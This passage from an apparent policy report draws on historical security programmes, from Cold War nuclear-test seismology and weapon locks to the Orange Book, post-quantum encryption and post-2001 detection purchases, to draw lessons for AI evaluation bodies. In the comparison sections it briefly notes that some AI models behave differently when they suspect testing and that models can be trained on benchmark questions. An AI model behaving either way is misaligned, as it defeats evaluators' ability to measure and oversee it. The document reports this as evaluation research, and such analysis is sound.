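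New measurements soon undermined that estimate. After further underground tests in Nevada in October 1958, American scientists concluded that the network's threshold was nearer 20 kilotons than 5. They also thought that 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes as expected would resemble an explosion of a given size. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker.

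The American delegate told his Soviet counterpart about the Nevada results on 5 January 1959. The next day the Panel on Seismic Improvement, a group of scientists advising the White House, met in Washington to look for ways to improve the network without adding staffed stations. Its March report outlined spending of about $18 million a year on seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years on experimental explosions. Federal support for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. *Memorandum for Killian* (Office of the Historian, 1959), which summarised the panel's advice for the president's science adviser, recommended treating the research as "a single package, centrally directed and funded".

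The Defense Department started the programme on 2 September 1959, less than six months after the panel reported, and gave the money to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961) put spending at $10 million in the first fiscal year and at a rate of about $66 million a year in the second, after the president announced a major expansion in May 1960. That rate can't have lasted long if *Seismology and the International Geophysical Year* (Hough, 2008) is right that VELA's seismic branch received $110.7 million between 1960 and 1963. Even so, a field whose funding had been less than $1 million a year received tens of millions within two years of the warning.

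VELA had produced useful results by 1962. Better earthquake records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Instruments in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly against background noise. American negotiators reduced their demand from between 12 and 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory to between 8 and 10, but the Soviet Union offered no more than three. VELA was only part of the reason for the change, because the Cuban missile crisis also made both sides more flexible.

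The treaty of 1963 therefore left underground tests out, partly because American officials thought they could not police a ban on them. Richards and Zavales conclude that monitoring did not reach the standard the United States had wanted in 1963 until the late 1960s. By their count, countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The money had come quickly, but the research took longer than the negotiations. If the research had started in 1954, when fallout first made a test ban a public issue, it might have been ready in time. Better science might still not have produced a full ban, because President Kennedy also needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate.

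Some of the early estimates were far too pessimistic. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the number had turned out to be approximately zero. Richards and Zavales also object that officials asked technical experts whether the monitoring network was good enough, which is a political question because a measured detection rate can't settle how much risk of cheating a government should accept.

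The agencies also had a stake in how difficult detection appeared to be. The Atomic Energy Commission, which designed and tested the weapons, first announced that instruments had detected RAINIER no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, the figure rose to 3,700 kilometres. Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, wrote that the Defense Department could be accused of leaking secrets that made detection look difficult. That department then paid for VELA, whose results mostly made detection look easier. ARPA's use of universities and outside laboratories may have helped, since their scientists had less reason to want detection to look difficult. But independence didn't remove national loyalties. Barth, writing about the 1950s talks, found that Soviet and American scientists split along national lines over instruments, theories and the handling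 of data.

VELA's most visible product was a worldwide network of standard seismographs, with 123 stations by 1967. *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, from the National Academies, puts VELA's contribution at about $9 million. American institutions added at least $2.7 million and foreign ones perhaps $6.5 million, for a total of about $18 million. Besides serving as a tool for checking treaties, the network provided earthquake data that helped establish the theory of plate tectonics.

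The network cost less than $1 million a year to run, but defense money stopped after 1967 and other agencies covered only part of the gap. The US Geological Survey asked for direct funding in its 1976 budget, but its parent department deleted the request. The next year the department supported the request, but the White House budget office deleted it. By then, three quarters of the stations had gone five years without a visit for maintenance or calibration. The scientists who reviewed the network wanted $860,000 a year for it, less than 5% of what it had cost to build.

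Seismic research had an unsteady budget too. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) records that ARPA's annual budget for it fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then recovered to $18 million by 1982. A university programme in the 1990s had budget trouble so regularly that many leading seismologists chose not to take part. AI safety evaluators who depend on specialists should expect unsteady funding to drive them away too.

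VELA also followed shocks. Fallout from an American test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew, which gave the campaign for a test ban its first argument. The Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Washington in October 1957, and the Eisenhower administration created ARPA in response a few months later. But no country had yet been caught hiding an underground test. VELA is evidence that a government can pay to detect a kind of event before it has happened, although alarm about other events gave the programme some help.

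### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the late 1950s the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. American law required the weapons to stay in American custody, but some bombs were loaded on allied aircraft, ready for take-off, with only a few American soldiers guarding them.

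Fred Iklé of RAND gave an early warning in a study of accidental and unauthorised detonation, which The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* dates to 15 October 1958. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, discussed custody in a closed session in February 1960 and toured the European bases later that year. They worried that the United States might have legally "lost possession" of weapons on allied planes, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), which appears to reproduce an archive's notes. A Los Alamos scientist who travelled with them took the problem to engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that built the weapons' non-nuclear parts, and the engineers soon had a lock to demonstrate.

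President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, then stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. This gave the armed forces and the allies a reason to accept the locks. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the options on 29 May 1962, and eight days later Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces. The order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962), recognised that the Atomic Energy Commission would need a supplementary appropriation. Congress can pass one partway through the year, which makes it much faster than the ordinary budget.

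The order came nearly four years after Iklé's study but only about 18 months after the tour of the bases. It did not get all the weapons locked, and in March 1963 the White House had to give the locks the highest national priority (National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). That August, officials put off a decision on locks for Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until they had a feasibility report (Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). The military was still fitting locks to some shorter-range weapons in the mid-1970s, and missiles on American submarines went without them throughout the Cold War.

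Nobody is known to have set off a nuclear weapon without authority. This is weak evidence that the locks work, because it is also true of the many weapons that had no locks. Public sources don't show how often a lock stopped someone, or how long one would delay a skilled technician with a stolen bomb.

Accidents are an obvious rival explanation for the order. In March 1958, seven months before Iklé's study, an American bomber accidentally dropped a bomb on Mars Bluff, South Carolina. The bomb had no nuclear core, but its conventional explosive injured six people. In January 1961, four days after Kennedy took office, a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One of the bombs went through most of its arming sequence as it fell.

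These events must have made warnings about nuclear weapons easier to believe, but the order does not fit them well. Both involved American bombers over the United States, while the order covered weapons in NATO commands. The order also dealt with a different danger, since American officials wanted the locks to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", in phrases the National Security Archive quotes. A government reacting mainly to Goldsboro would have started with the bombers at home and with better safety switches.

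The Berlin crisis of 1961 is a more likely explanation for the decision. According to OpEdNews, it made a war in Europe seem possible and led to a review of the weapons there, which recommended steps to prevent the seizure of those assigned to allied forces and concluded that the locks would help. The Cuban missile crisis came four months after the order, so it can't explain the decision, though it may explain the higher priority in 1963. The locks came before any seizure or unauthorised launch, but at a time when officials had unusually good reasons to imagine one.

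### Testing computers against the Orange Book

Computer security became a problem in the 1960s, when time-sharing let several people use one machine simultaneously. Defence and intelligence agencies wanted to know whether an ordinary user could read classified files on the same computer. The Defense Department set up a task force under Willis Ware of RAND, and its 1970 report warned that no existing system could safely keep users apart in an open environment. Over the next few years, government "tiger teams" tried to break into computer systems and usually succeeded.

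Even so, 13 years passed between Ware's report and a working set of criteria. The Defense Department opened a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. In August 1983 the centre published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. It sorted products into seven classes.

| Class | What a product needed |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing, because this class was for products that failed to reach a higher one |
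| C1 | Controls that let users protect their own files from others |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of who did what |
| B1 | Security labels on data, with access rules that users could not override |
| B2 | A formal security policy, a well-structured design and a search for hidden channels that could leak data |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse thoroughly and hard to tamper with |
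| A1 | The same functions as B3, with mathematical proof that the design followed the policy |

A manufacturer submitted a product voluntarily, and a government team studied its design documents, tested it and assigned it a class. The NSA paid for the evaluation, which removed the incentive to please a paying client. But this also made the number of evaluations depend on how many trained staff the NSA had, and manufacturers could not pay for faster results.

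An evaluation often took years, during which the manufacturer released new versions, so a buyer who wanted a rated product could end up with an old one. Microsoft's Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in the summer of 1996 and received its C2 rating about 40 months later, in late 1999, only weeks before Windows 2000 replaced it. The rating also covered only a specific configuration, which could be inconvenient. The earlier Windows NT 3.5 earned C2 as a stand-alone machine with no network connection, but most offices used it on a network.

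The government paid for security evaluations but did not make sure that anyone would buy the evaluated products. Its own purchasing was supposed to create the demand. A 1987 policy told federal agencies to have C2 protection on most multi-user systems within five years, under the slogan "C2 by '92". But agencies could get exceptions or accept a manufacturer's claim that its product was designed to meet C2, so they had little need to wait for a finished evaluation. Demand was even weaker for A1, the highest rating. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a system meant to reach A1, then cancelled it in 1990 after deciding that too few customers would buy it.

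In 1984 a presidential directive extended the NSA's role to sensitive but unclassified government computers. Many legislators disliked giving a military intelligence agency influence over civilian systems. The Computer Security Act of 1987 therefore put the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST, in charge of security standards for unclassified federal computers and left classified ones to the NSA. The bureau had far less staff and money than the NSA, and the law directed it to draw on the NSA's technical advice.

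After the division, the testing programme continued at the NSA for more than a decade, but civilian agencies were left with a standards body that ran no comparable testing of its own. NIST and the NSA set out how they would cooperate in a 1989 agreement, which critics in Congress thought gave the NSA too much influence. In the late 1990s the two agencies jointly moved product testing to private laboratories, using an international standard called the Common Criteria. The move increased testing capacity, but manufacturers now choose and pay the laboratory, which creates a conflict of interest that the NSA's free evaluations had avoided.

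CAISI's position in 2026 is similar in one respect, because it has a public mission while the NSA has the secret methods and far larger resources. The 1987 law suggests that a legal mandate alone won't make the civilian body an equal partner. But the division also left a civilian agency free to work in the open, which helped later when NIST had to choose new encryption.

Stewart Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls security standards backed by testing "at best a partial success", though still the closest thing to an answer. The Orange Book gave manufacturers a shared list of basic security features, and many of them, such as individual logins and audit records, became normal. It did much less to show whether ordinary products could resist a determined attacker.

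The programme began without a public disaster. The Morris worm, the best-known early internet attack, came in 1988, five years after the Orange Book. Tiger teams' break-ins gave officials something close to the shock of a real attack without the damage, because a successful break-in is more persuasive than a theoretical warning. It still took a decade to turn those demonstrations into a testing programme.

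### Encryption that quantum computers cannot break

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly solve the mathematical problems behind most public-key encryption. Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret without having shared one beforehand, and it protects almost all online banking and shopping. No computer capable of this attack existed then, and none is publicly known now. But a spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them once such a computer exists, so data that must stay secret for 20 years needs protection well before one is built.

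Researchers worked on quantum-resistant cryptography for two decades with no deadline. In August 2015 the NSA announced that it planned to adopt such methods, and in 2016 NIST opened a public competition to choose them. Teams from around the world submitted 82 designs, of which 69 met the entry requirements. NIST published those 69 and invited anyone to attack them. Universities or companies already paid most of the designers and attackers, so NIST got extensive testing for the cost of running the contest.

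Researchers found serious faults in two of the designs before either became a standard. In February 2022 one researcher showed how to break Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, two others broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, just after NIST had kept it in the contest as a possible later standard. NIST chose four designs in July 2022 and published its first three standards in August 2024, eight years after opening the competition and 30 years after Shor's result.

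NIST's post-quantum cryptography competition is also the best evidence here for deliberately funding several attempts at once. With 69 entries, the failure of two promising designs did little harm. NIST ran the process and made the final choice, while outside researchers decided what to attack and how. NIST had a particular reason to want this openness, because documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 had strengthened suspicions that the NSA had planted a weakness in a method from an earlier NIST standard. NIST stopped recommending that method the following year.

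Moving to the new encryption standards will cost more than choosing them did. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal civilian systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. Each agency has to find and replace its old encryption, mostly from its own budget. A 2022 presidential memorandum set 2035 as the target for removing as much of the risk as feasible. NIST's draft timetable of November 2024 would discourage common forms of the old encryption after 2030 and disallow them in federal systems after 2035. The NSA's schedule is stricter and requires most new equipment for national security systems to comply from 1 January 2027, less than a month away.

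Adoption has been fastest where a few companies control the software. Google and others turned the new methods on by default in their browsers. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported that the new methods protected more than half of the human traffic reaching its network. That share has presumably grown in 2026 as people have updated their devices, but it covers only the step in which two computers agree on a key. Replacing digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine, has barely begun on the public web. Factory controllers, bank machines and other long-lived equipment will take even longer.

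Nobody yet knows whether the new encryption will withstand the quantum computers it was designed to resist. It has survived years of public attempts to break it, which is reassuring but not proof. The case that this programme began without a crisis is stronger than for the other programmes, because no quantum computer had broken anyone's encryption. The Snowden disclosures probably affected how NIST ran the contest more than whether it held one.

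### Comparing the programmes

| | Project VELA | Coded weapon locks | Orange Book | Post-quantum encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | Government scientists, after new test data | A RAND analyst, then members of Congress | A Defense Department task force | A mathematician |
| Who controlled the budget | ARPA | Atomic Energy Commission | NSA | NIST for the contest, each user for the migration |
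| What forced a decision | Treaty talks already under way | A halt to sending weapons to allies | Successful break-ins, then a weak purchasing rule | The NSA's announcement, then official deadlines |
| Time to a usable tool | About 3 years for useful results, 8 to 10 for the desired capability | Nearly 4 years to the order, longer to fit the locks | 13 years to the criteria | 30 years from the warning, 8 from the start of the contest |
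| Did it work? | Yes, but too late for the 1963 treaty | Probably, but the record can't prove it | Partly | Too early to know |
| Was a shock absent? | No, though no hidden underground test had come to light | No, because of the Berlin crisis and several accidents | Mostly | Yes, for the danger itself |

The seismologists' warning led to funding within months because American diplomats were already negotiating with Soviet ones and needed an answer. The quality of the warning doesn't explain the speed, since it was based on useful data from two explosions and turned out to be too pessimistic. Shor's result was a mathematical proof, but no government programme followed for more than 20 years.

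Kennedy and Bundy deliberately created similar pressure by withholding weapons that the allies wanted. The Orange Book programme lacked this pressure because agencies could keep buying unrated computers. Making defence contracts depend on AI tests would apply it, but only if the government refuses untested models. Otherwise agencies will be able to ignore the rule, as they could ignore "C2 by '92", the 1992 deadline for meeting the Orange Book's C2 rating.

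Central control of the money was also of limited importance. ARPA's control helped VELA start quickly, but the seismograph network decayed after ARPA left because no other agency considered it their responsibility. NIST controlled very little of the money behind the post-quantum contest but still got a result because it controlled the choice of standard. Neither case suggests that a central body can manage without maintenance funding.

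### Why four cases prove so little

People remember the programmes that someone funded, but a warning that officials ignored may survive only as a memo in an archive, if at all. We therefore can't tell from these four histories how often officials acted early on warnings. Suppose that officials received 50 serious warnings about security in these decades and acted early on four. Their success rate would be 8%, but if they had received only five warnings, it would be 80%.

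*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people were already using them as models for AI. That is a sensible way to check popular comparisons, but it can't show how often early action happens. The cases in this section can't show that either, and they are also biased towards American programmes that left English-language records.

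Historians may also overlook early successes, because a programme that quietly prevents a disaster may seem unnecessary afterwards. This opposite bias is unlikely to cancel out the missing failures, since even a dull programme leaves behind budgets, contracts and retired staff that historians can consult.

A better study would start from warnings and track what followed. A researcher could take every recommendation that the Defense Science Board or RAND made in a given year, then check which ones received money, how soon, and what had happened in the meantime. Requests rejected inside government would be harder to find, but some left records, such as the deleted budget lines for the seismograph network. Another example comes from VELA, a famous success. Its experiment on muffling explosions in underground cavities stopped for a time because officials declined to pay for further drilling,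 though experts thought the work important.

The four programmes are enough to refute the claim that governments never pay before a disaster, but not to estimate how likely early payment is.

### Where the comparison with AI testing fails

The US government owned the nuclear weapons it wanted to lock, so Kennedy could order changes to a known stock of bombs. Private companies own frontier models, and once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall every copy. Evaluating a model is also harder than locking a bomb. Engineers could fit a lock to keep people out without understanding everything the bomb might do, but an evaluator has to discover what a model can do.

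The encryption contest made it easy to tell when a design had failed, because anyone could attack a published design and other people could check the attack within days. AI models are harder to test this way because developers don't publish their most capable ones for everyone to attack, and evaluators often disagree about what a score means. Prizes for outsiders who find faults might reproduce some of the contest's strengths, but only where developers give those outsiders enough access.

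In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker of Stanford finds that checks on nuclear arms and checks on AI both have to protect sensitive information and cope with well-funded opponents. But he expects states to be less willing to pay for costly checks on AI while they give its dangers low priority. He also notes that each of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of a weaker one, and recommends building an incomplete system for AI early so that governments can extend it quickly when they want to. That advice applies to test laboratories as well as treaties.

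A seismograph in Norway can record an explosion in Kazakhstan without the permission of the country that set it off, whereas an AI evaluator usually needs the developer's consent. A 5-kiloton explosion in a given rock also produced the same seismic waves in 1970 as in 1960, so each year's research added to the last, and late results were still useful. Countries could find new ways to hide an explosion, but monitoring did not change the explosion itself, while some AI models already behave differently when something suggests they are being tested.

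The Orange Book programme is the closest match, because it dealt with commercial products that changed while evaluators were testing them, but AI changes much faster. At UK AISI's four-month doubling rate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about a thousandfold in the 40 months it took to rate Windows NT 4.0. The trend probably won't hold exactly for that long, but even a rating that took ten months would describe a model that developers had already replaced.

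The NSA eventually responded to its delays by training manufacturers' staff to extend a product's rating to new versions, subject to NSA review. AI evaluators could do something similar for minor updates and save full evaluations for major ones, though it is difficult to tell which updates are minor. A new version of an operating system came with a list of its programmers' changes, but a developer who trains a model further has no such list of what the model has learned to do.

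## Case histories of security programmes built after an attack

The programmes in the previous section began before the disasters they guarded against. American officials built the ones in this section after people had died, usually with far more money and less time to plan. Auditors later examined most of them, so we can compare how quickly the money came with what it bought.

### Airport explosives detection before 2001

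In December 1988 a suitcase bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Airport X-ray machines could not detect plastic explosives. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, had already ordered six machines that searched bags with neutrons, and planned to make US airlines install more over five years at a cost of about $897 million. *Aviation Security* (1994), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, describes what happened to that plan.

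In May 1990 a presidential commission opposed a plan to make airlines buy a machine for detecting explosives. If the machine had been set to detect the amount of explosive that investigators thought had destroyed Flight 103 over Lockerbie, it would have raised far too many false alarms. FAA staff had based its specifications on their own estimates, and nobody had tested how little explosive could bring down a pressurised aircraft. The airlines came close to having to spend almost $900 million on a machine that might have missed a bomb like the one used at Lockerbie.

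Congress passed an aviation security law in October 1990, with the goal of getting better equipment into airports by November 1993. The FAA's security research budget rose from $9.9 million in fiscal 1989 to $35.9 million in 1994. But the FAA did not publish the standard that baggage scanners had to meet until September 1993, two months before the target date, so manufacturers worked for most of the three years without final requirements. The standard specified which explosives a scanner had to detect, in what quantities and how reliably, how many bags an hour it had to process, and how many false alarms it could raise.

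By December 1993 FAA was funding 40 detection projects. It had tested seven devices in the laboratory, and none fully met the standard. It had also spent more than $20 million on nuclear methods with little result. In September 1994 GAO's *Aviation Security* warned that airports might not get the new equipment for several years. In December 1994, six years after Lockerbie but only 15 months after the standard, FAA certified its first scanner, the CTX-5000, which used computed tomography, a method borrowed from hospitals.

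Airlines were responsible for screening bags and paying for the screening, and they were reluctant to buy scanners that cost about $1 million each. GAO's *Aviation Security* (1996) cites an FAA estimate that equipping the 75 busiest airports would cost between $400 million and $2.2 billion. Nearly two years after the scanner was certified, airlines were still trying it out at two American airports and one abroad.

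In July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, and many people suspected a bomb. Within months Congress had provided $198 million for aviation security, including $144.2 million for equipment. Investigators eventually ruled out terrorism. In *Aviation Security*, Stefani (1998), an official in the Transportation Department's inspector general's office, told Congress how the spending had gone.

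The department had wanted all the equipment in place by December 1997. By May 1998, only a third of the 54 certified scanners FAA had bought were installed. Some raised false alarms at rates up to 169% above the certification standard, partly because FAA's laboratory test bags lacked food and other ordinary items that set the machines off. GAO had urged FAA in 1994 to test scanners at airports before certifying them, but FAA officials objected to the extra time and cost.

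Ten of the eleven scanners that Stefani's office reviewed screened fewer than 200 bags a day, though they were certified to screen 225 an hour. Congress had paid for working equipment without settling who had to use it. FAA and the airlines were still arguing over who would pay for maintenance and training. FAA had not finalised the agreements for handing over the machines, according to *Deployment of Explosives-Detection Systems*, a summary of the department's audit.

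### The baggage deadline after 11 September

In November 2001, Congress passed a security law that required every checked bag to be screened for explosives by the end of 2002, even though the 11 September attackers had hijacked aircraft and did not need a bomb in the hold. Airlines had previously screened only some checked bags. The law also created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and made it responsible for buying the machines and screening the bags, which ended the argument with the airlines over who should do it.

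TSA hired Boeing and Siemens on 7 June 2002, less than seven months before the deadline, under a $1.37 billion contract to install and maintain baggage screening equipment at 438 airports (Boeing, 2002). People in the industry had expected the award months earlier. Sources told Government Executive that TSA officials had delayed it by arguing over how much influence the agency's new acquisition division should have (*TSA awards baggage screening contract to Boeing*, 2002). Putting TSA in charge had moved part of the dispute inside the agency.

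TSA missed the deadline at some airports, and Congress gave those airports another year. Berrick (2005), in *Aviation Security*, testified for GAO that TSA had not fully met the later deadline either. But by September 2004 it had installed about 1,200 scanners and 6,000 trace detectors, which analyse swabs for explosive residue, at more than 400 airports. After TWA 800, FAA had taken about a year and a half to install 18 certified scanners. In a survey of 263 airports in early 2004, security directors estimated that scanners or trace detectors screened an average of 98% of checked bags, but 88% at the 21 largest airports.

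TSA could move this fast because certified scanners were already on sale. Three of the four scanner models for which TSA published processing speeds belonged to the CTX family, which FAA had first certified in 1994. FAA had spent $153.3 million on explosives detection research from fiscal 1991 to 1996, about a ninth of the value of the Boeing contract. The first certified scanner came 50 months after the 1990 law. If TSA had started from nothing in November 2001 and worked at the same pace, it would have had its first certified scanner in January 2006. More money would probably have shortened the wait, though some of the problems were technical.

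### What the baggage deadline cost

Baggage scanners are most efficient on the conveyor belts behind the check-in desks, but installing them there often means rebuilding part of the terminal. TSA officials said they had neither the time nor the money to do that everywhere, so they put most of the machines in airport lobbies and planned to move to conveyor systems later.

According to Berrick, a typical lobby unit of one scanner and three trace detectors processed 376 bags an hour with 19 screeners. A scanner on a conveyor could process about 425 bags an hour with the equivalent of 4.25 screeners. Screening 1,000 bags an hour therefore took about 51 people in a lobby and 10 with a conveyor system. Lobby screeners also had to lift every bag on and off the machines, and injuries became a significant concern at many airports. The queues were a security risk too, because they created crowds in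 public lobbies that could be attacked.

TSA and airport associations estimated that conveyor systems would cost between $3 billion and more than $5 billion. At the nine airports where TSA had agreed to help pay for them, it expected to save about $1 billion over seven years and recover its initial investment in just over a year. But it had agreed to spend $957 million at those nine and said it had no budget for new agreements, and the president's request for fiscal 2006 covered only the existing ones. Congress and TSA had paid for the machines in the emergency but were slow to pay for the changes that would have made them cheaper to run. By March 2005, TSA had still not worked out which other airports would save the most.

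TSA also managed the contract poorly. According to the Associated Press's *TSA Accused of Overpaying Boeing for Airport Security Contract*, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that TSA had overpaid Boeing by at least $49 million. TSA had paid at least $44 million in fees meant to reward good performance without evaluating Boeing's work. GAO reported that TSA later reviewed the fees and judged their structure reasonable because companies had competed for the contract. Even if the inspector general was right, the overpayment was about 4% of a contract then valued at $1.2 billion. The lobby installations, which were legal and mostly deliberate, probably cost the public far more.

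A certified machine can also stop meeting the standard. In 2015 and 2016 the department tested a sample of trace detectors and liquid scanners already in use and found that some no longer met detection requirements. TSA had required staff to calibrate them, but calibration showed only that they were minimally working. TSA began requiring fuller reviews in 2020, according to GAO. TSA had also revised its requirements for the scanners in January 2010 and then had difficulty deploying scanners that met them, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*.

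### Radiation monitors at the border

After 2001, officials also feared that terrorists might smuggle a nuclear weapon, or the material for one, into the country. Customs officers came to screen nearly all trucks at land borders and shipping containers at seaports with portal monitors, large radiation detectors that vehicles drive through. The monitors detect radiation but cannot identify its source, so cat litter and granite set them off. An officer must then check the cargo with a handheld device.

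In April 2005 the Department of Homeland Security created the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office and assigned it to build monitors that could distinguish dangerous material from harmless material. The office planned to replace many of the existing monitors for $2 billion to $3 billion, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013). The freight news outlet FreightWaves reported that each new monitor would cost about $825,000 over its life, compared with $305,000 for the old type.

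Small government studies in 2004 and 2005 had already given reasons for caution. In the second, the new type of monitor was no better at detection than the old one but raised fewer false alarms. GAO asked for a cost-benefit analysis in March 2006, and the office produced one in June. In July it awarded contracts for both development and production. GAO concluded in October, according to its later testimony, that the office had no sound analytical basis for its decision to buy. The office did not begin testing the monitors it had ordered until February 2007.

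The US Domestic Nuclear Detection Office designed its tests of new radiation monitors badly. It let the contractors run almost all of the test materials through their machines beforehand and adjust the software to recognise them. The Government Accountability Office objected in 2007 that this could make the monitors look better than they were. AI evaluators have the same problem when a model has trained on a benchmark's questions.

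Congress then stepped in. From 2007 it barred the department from spending money on full-scale purchases until the secretary certified that the new monitors gave a "significant increase in operational effectiveness" (GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*). The department had to define that phrase, and in July 2008 it published six criteria. At the first inspection point, the new monitors had to:

- detect nuclear material at least as well as the old ones when nothing else in the cargo was radioactive
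- do better when harmless radioactive goods might hide it
- detect medical and industrial sources at least as well
- send at least 80% fewer harmless trucks for a second inspection

The other two criteria covered the second inspection, where the new monitors had to halve the chance of mistaking nuclear material for something else and let officers release harmless trucks faster than they could with handheld devices.

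The department also made its tests more rigorous, but GAO still doubted that the monitors were worth their price. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2009) pointed out that the new monitors could pass with only a marginal improvement in detecting some weapons materials, which was the old monitors' main weakness. Because the requirement was so weak, even rigorous testing could have led to a very expensive purchase.

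The monitors still failed when customs officers tried them at working ports. In early 2009 the new monitors flagged more trucks for a second inspection than the old ones, and the officers stopped the trial after about two weeks. Engineers then changed the software so that it took more radiation to trigger an alarm, which generally makes a detector more likely to miss something. In the next trial the new monitors flagged 70% fewer trucks than the old ones, but the criteria required a reduction of at least 80%.

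Most of those 30 stops came from false alarms for weapons material, which forced officers to search the trucks thoroughly. One monitor also shut down without alerting anyone. Trucks would have passed through unscreened if the old monitors had not been running alongside it.

The office cut its plan to using the monitors only for second inspections, at about $350 million. In the last trial, in late 2010, the monitors failed six of ten criteria. They sometimes did not turn on in the morning or run for a full day, and direct sunlight interfered with them. The secretary told Congress in October 2011 that she was cancelling the programme, more than five years after the office had signed the contracts.

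The decision was not well documented. Officials said the monitors worked only if trucks averaged two miles an hour, which they thought impossible to enforce at ports, but they could not show GAO any analysis supporting this. The office's acting director later told Congress that truck weigh stations could enforce that speed.

The nuclear office had the kind of authority that supporters of a single priority-setting body want for AI testing. It coordinated national policy on detection, developed the equipment and bought it for other agencies. This helped it start quickly, but it also meant the office ran the early tests of machines it had already decided to buy. Congress and the customs service prevented the full purchase because they did not depend on the office's judgement.

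The office's own review of the programme listed 32 lessons. Among them were to avoid combining risky development with options for very expensive purchases in one contract, to finish each phase before starting the next regardless of schedule, and to watch for managers whose strong belief in a programme leads them to ignore early signs of trouble. The office completed the review in November 2012, only because a senior official ordered it. Headquarters staff could not show GAO a similar review for any other cancelled programme in the department, although in 2007 the same office had cancelled plans to buy another cargo scanner and turned that project into research (GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*).

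### The BioWatch upgrade

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax, which killed five people. The government announced BioWatch in January 2003 and had air samplers running in American cities within months. Staff collect the filters by hand and take them to a laboratory, so detecting a release can take 12 to 36 hours. The Department of Homeland Security planned a new generation of devices that would analyse the air themselves and report within hours. In 2011 it estimated that the new system would cost $5.8 billion over its lifetime.

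GAO reported in 2012 that the department had approved the upgrade in 2009 without properly establishing that it needed it or comparing it fairly with alternatives. The department cancelled the purchase in April 2014. In 2015 GAO found that, because officials had rushed to deploy the original network in 2003, they had never set requirements for what it should be able to detect. The department still lacked reliable information about the network's abilities, so nobody could say how much better a replacement needed to be.

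BioWatch was deployed quickly, and its original samplers may have been a reasonable emergency measure, but the Department of Homeland Security then ran them for more than a decade without finding out what they could do. An AI testing body that rushed out a test after an incident could make the same mistake if it never later checked what a pass meant.

### The Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation

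According to the Modern War Institute, home-made bombs killed about 2,640 American service members in Iraq and Afghanistan, nearly half of those whose cause of death was known. In 2006 the Defense Department created the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) to find ways to stop the bombs. JIEDDO received $18 billion from 2006 to 2011 for jammers, sensors, training and intelligence on the networks that made the bombs. That averages $3 billion a year, roughly 300 times CAISI's annual funding.

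GAO found that JIEDDO never produced a comprehensive strategic plan or a way to measure whether the technology it bought worked, according to an article by Nicholas Dockery, an Army special forces officer, for the institute. Some equipment performed poorly, or worked only with the manufacturer's staff there to maintain it. Dockery partly blames a lack of feedback from the soldiers who used it.

The organisation's record may have improved later. In 2015 the department's inspector general reviewed 95 projects that the organisation had continued or ended since 2012, and found that it had decided on eight, costing $112.5 million, without an adequate assessment. If the auditors examined all 95 equally closely, the other 87 decisions had some proper basis, which suggests a large improvement over earlier years. But the armed services and field commands were still not sending enough data to show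 whether devices worked.

JIEDDO had funding and was supposed to lead the whole counter-bomb effort, but it did not control other organisations' projects and could not make them report what they were doing or what had worked. The Defense Department had no list of its counter-bomb projects, so in 2012 GAO used a survey to count them and found 1,340. JIEDDO is therefore weak evidence against creating a body that can actually set priorities.

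### Was the haste justified?

People who defend crisis spending accept that it involves waste but argue that delay can cost more. In 2002 nobody knew whether another attack was coming, and most checked bags were still flying unscreened. Suppose, using invented figures, that rushing the baggage machines into lobbies added $2 billion to their cost and a successful attack would have cost $50 billion. The rush would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such an attack by more than four percentage points. A large amount of waste can therefore be reasonable when there is no existing protection.

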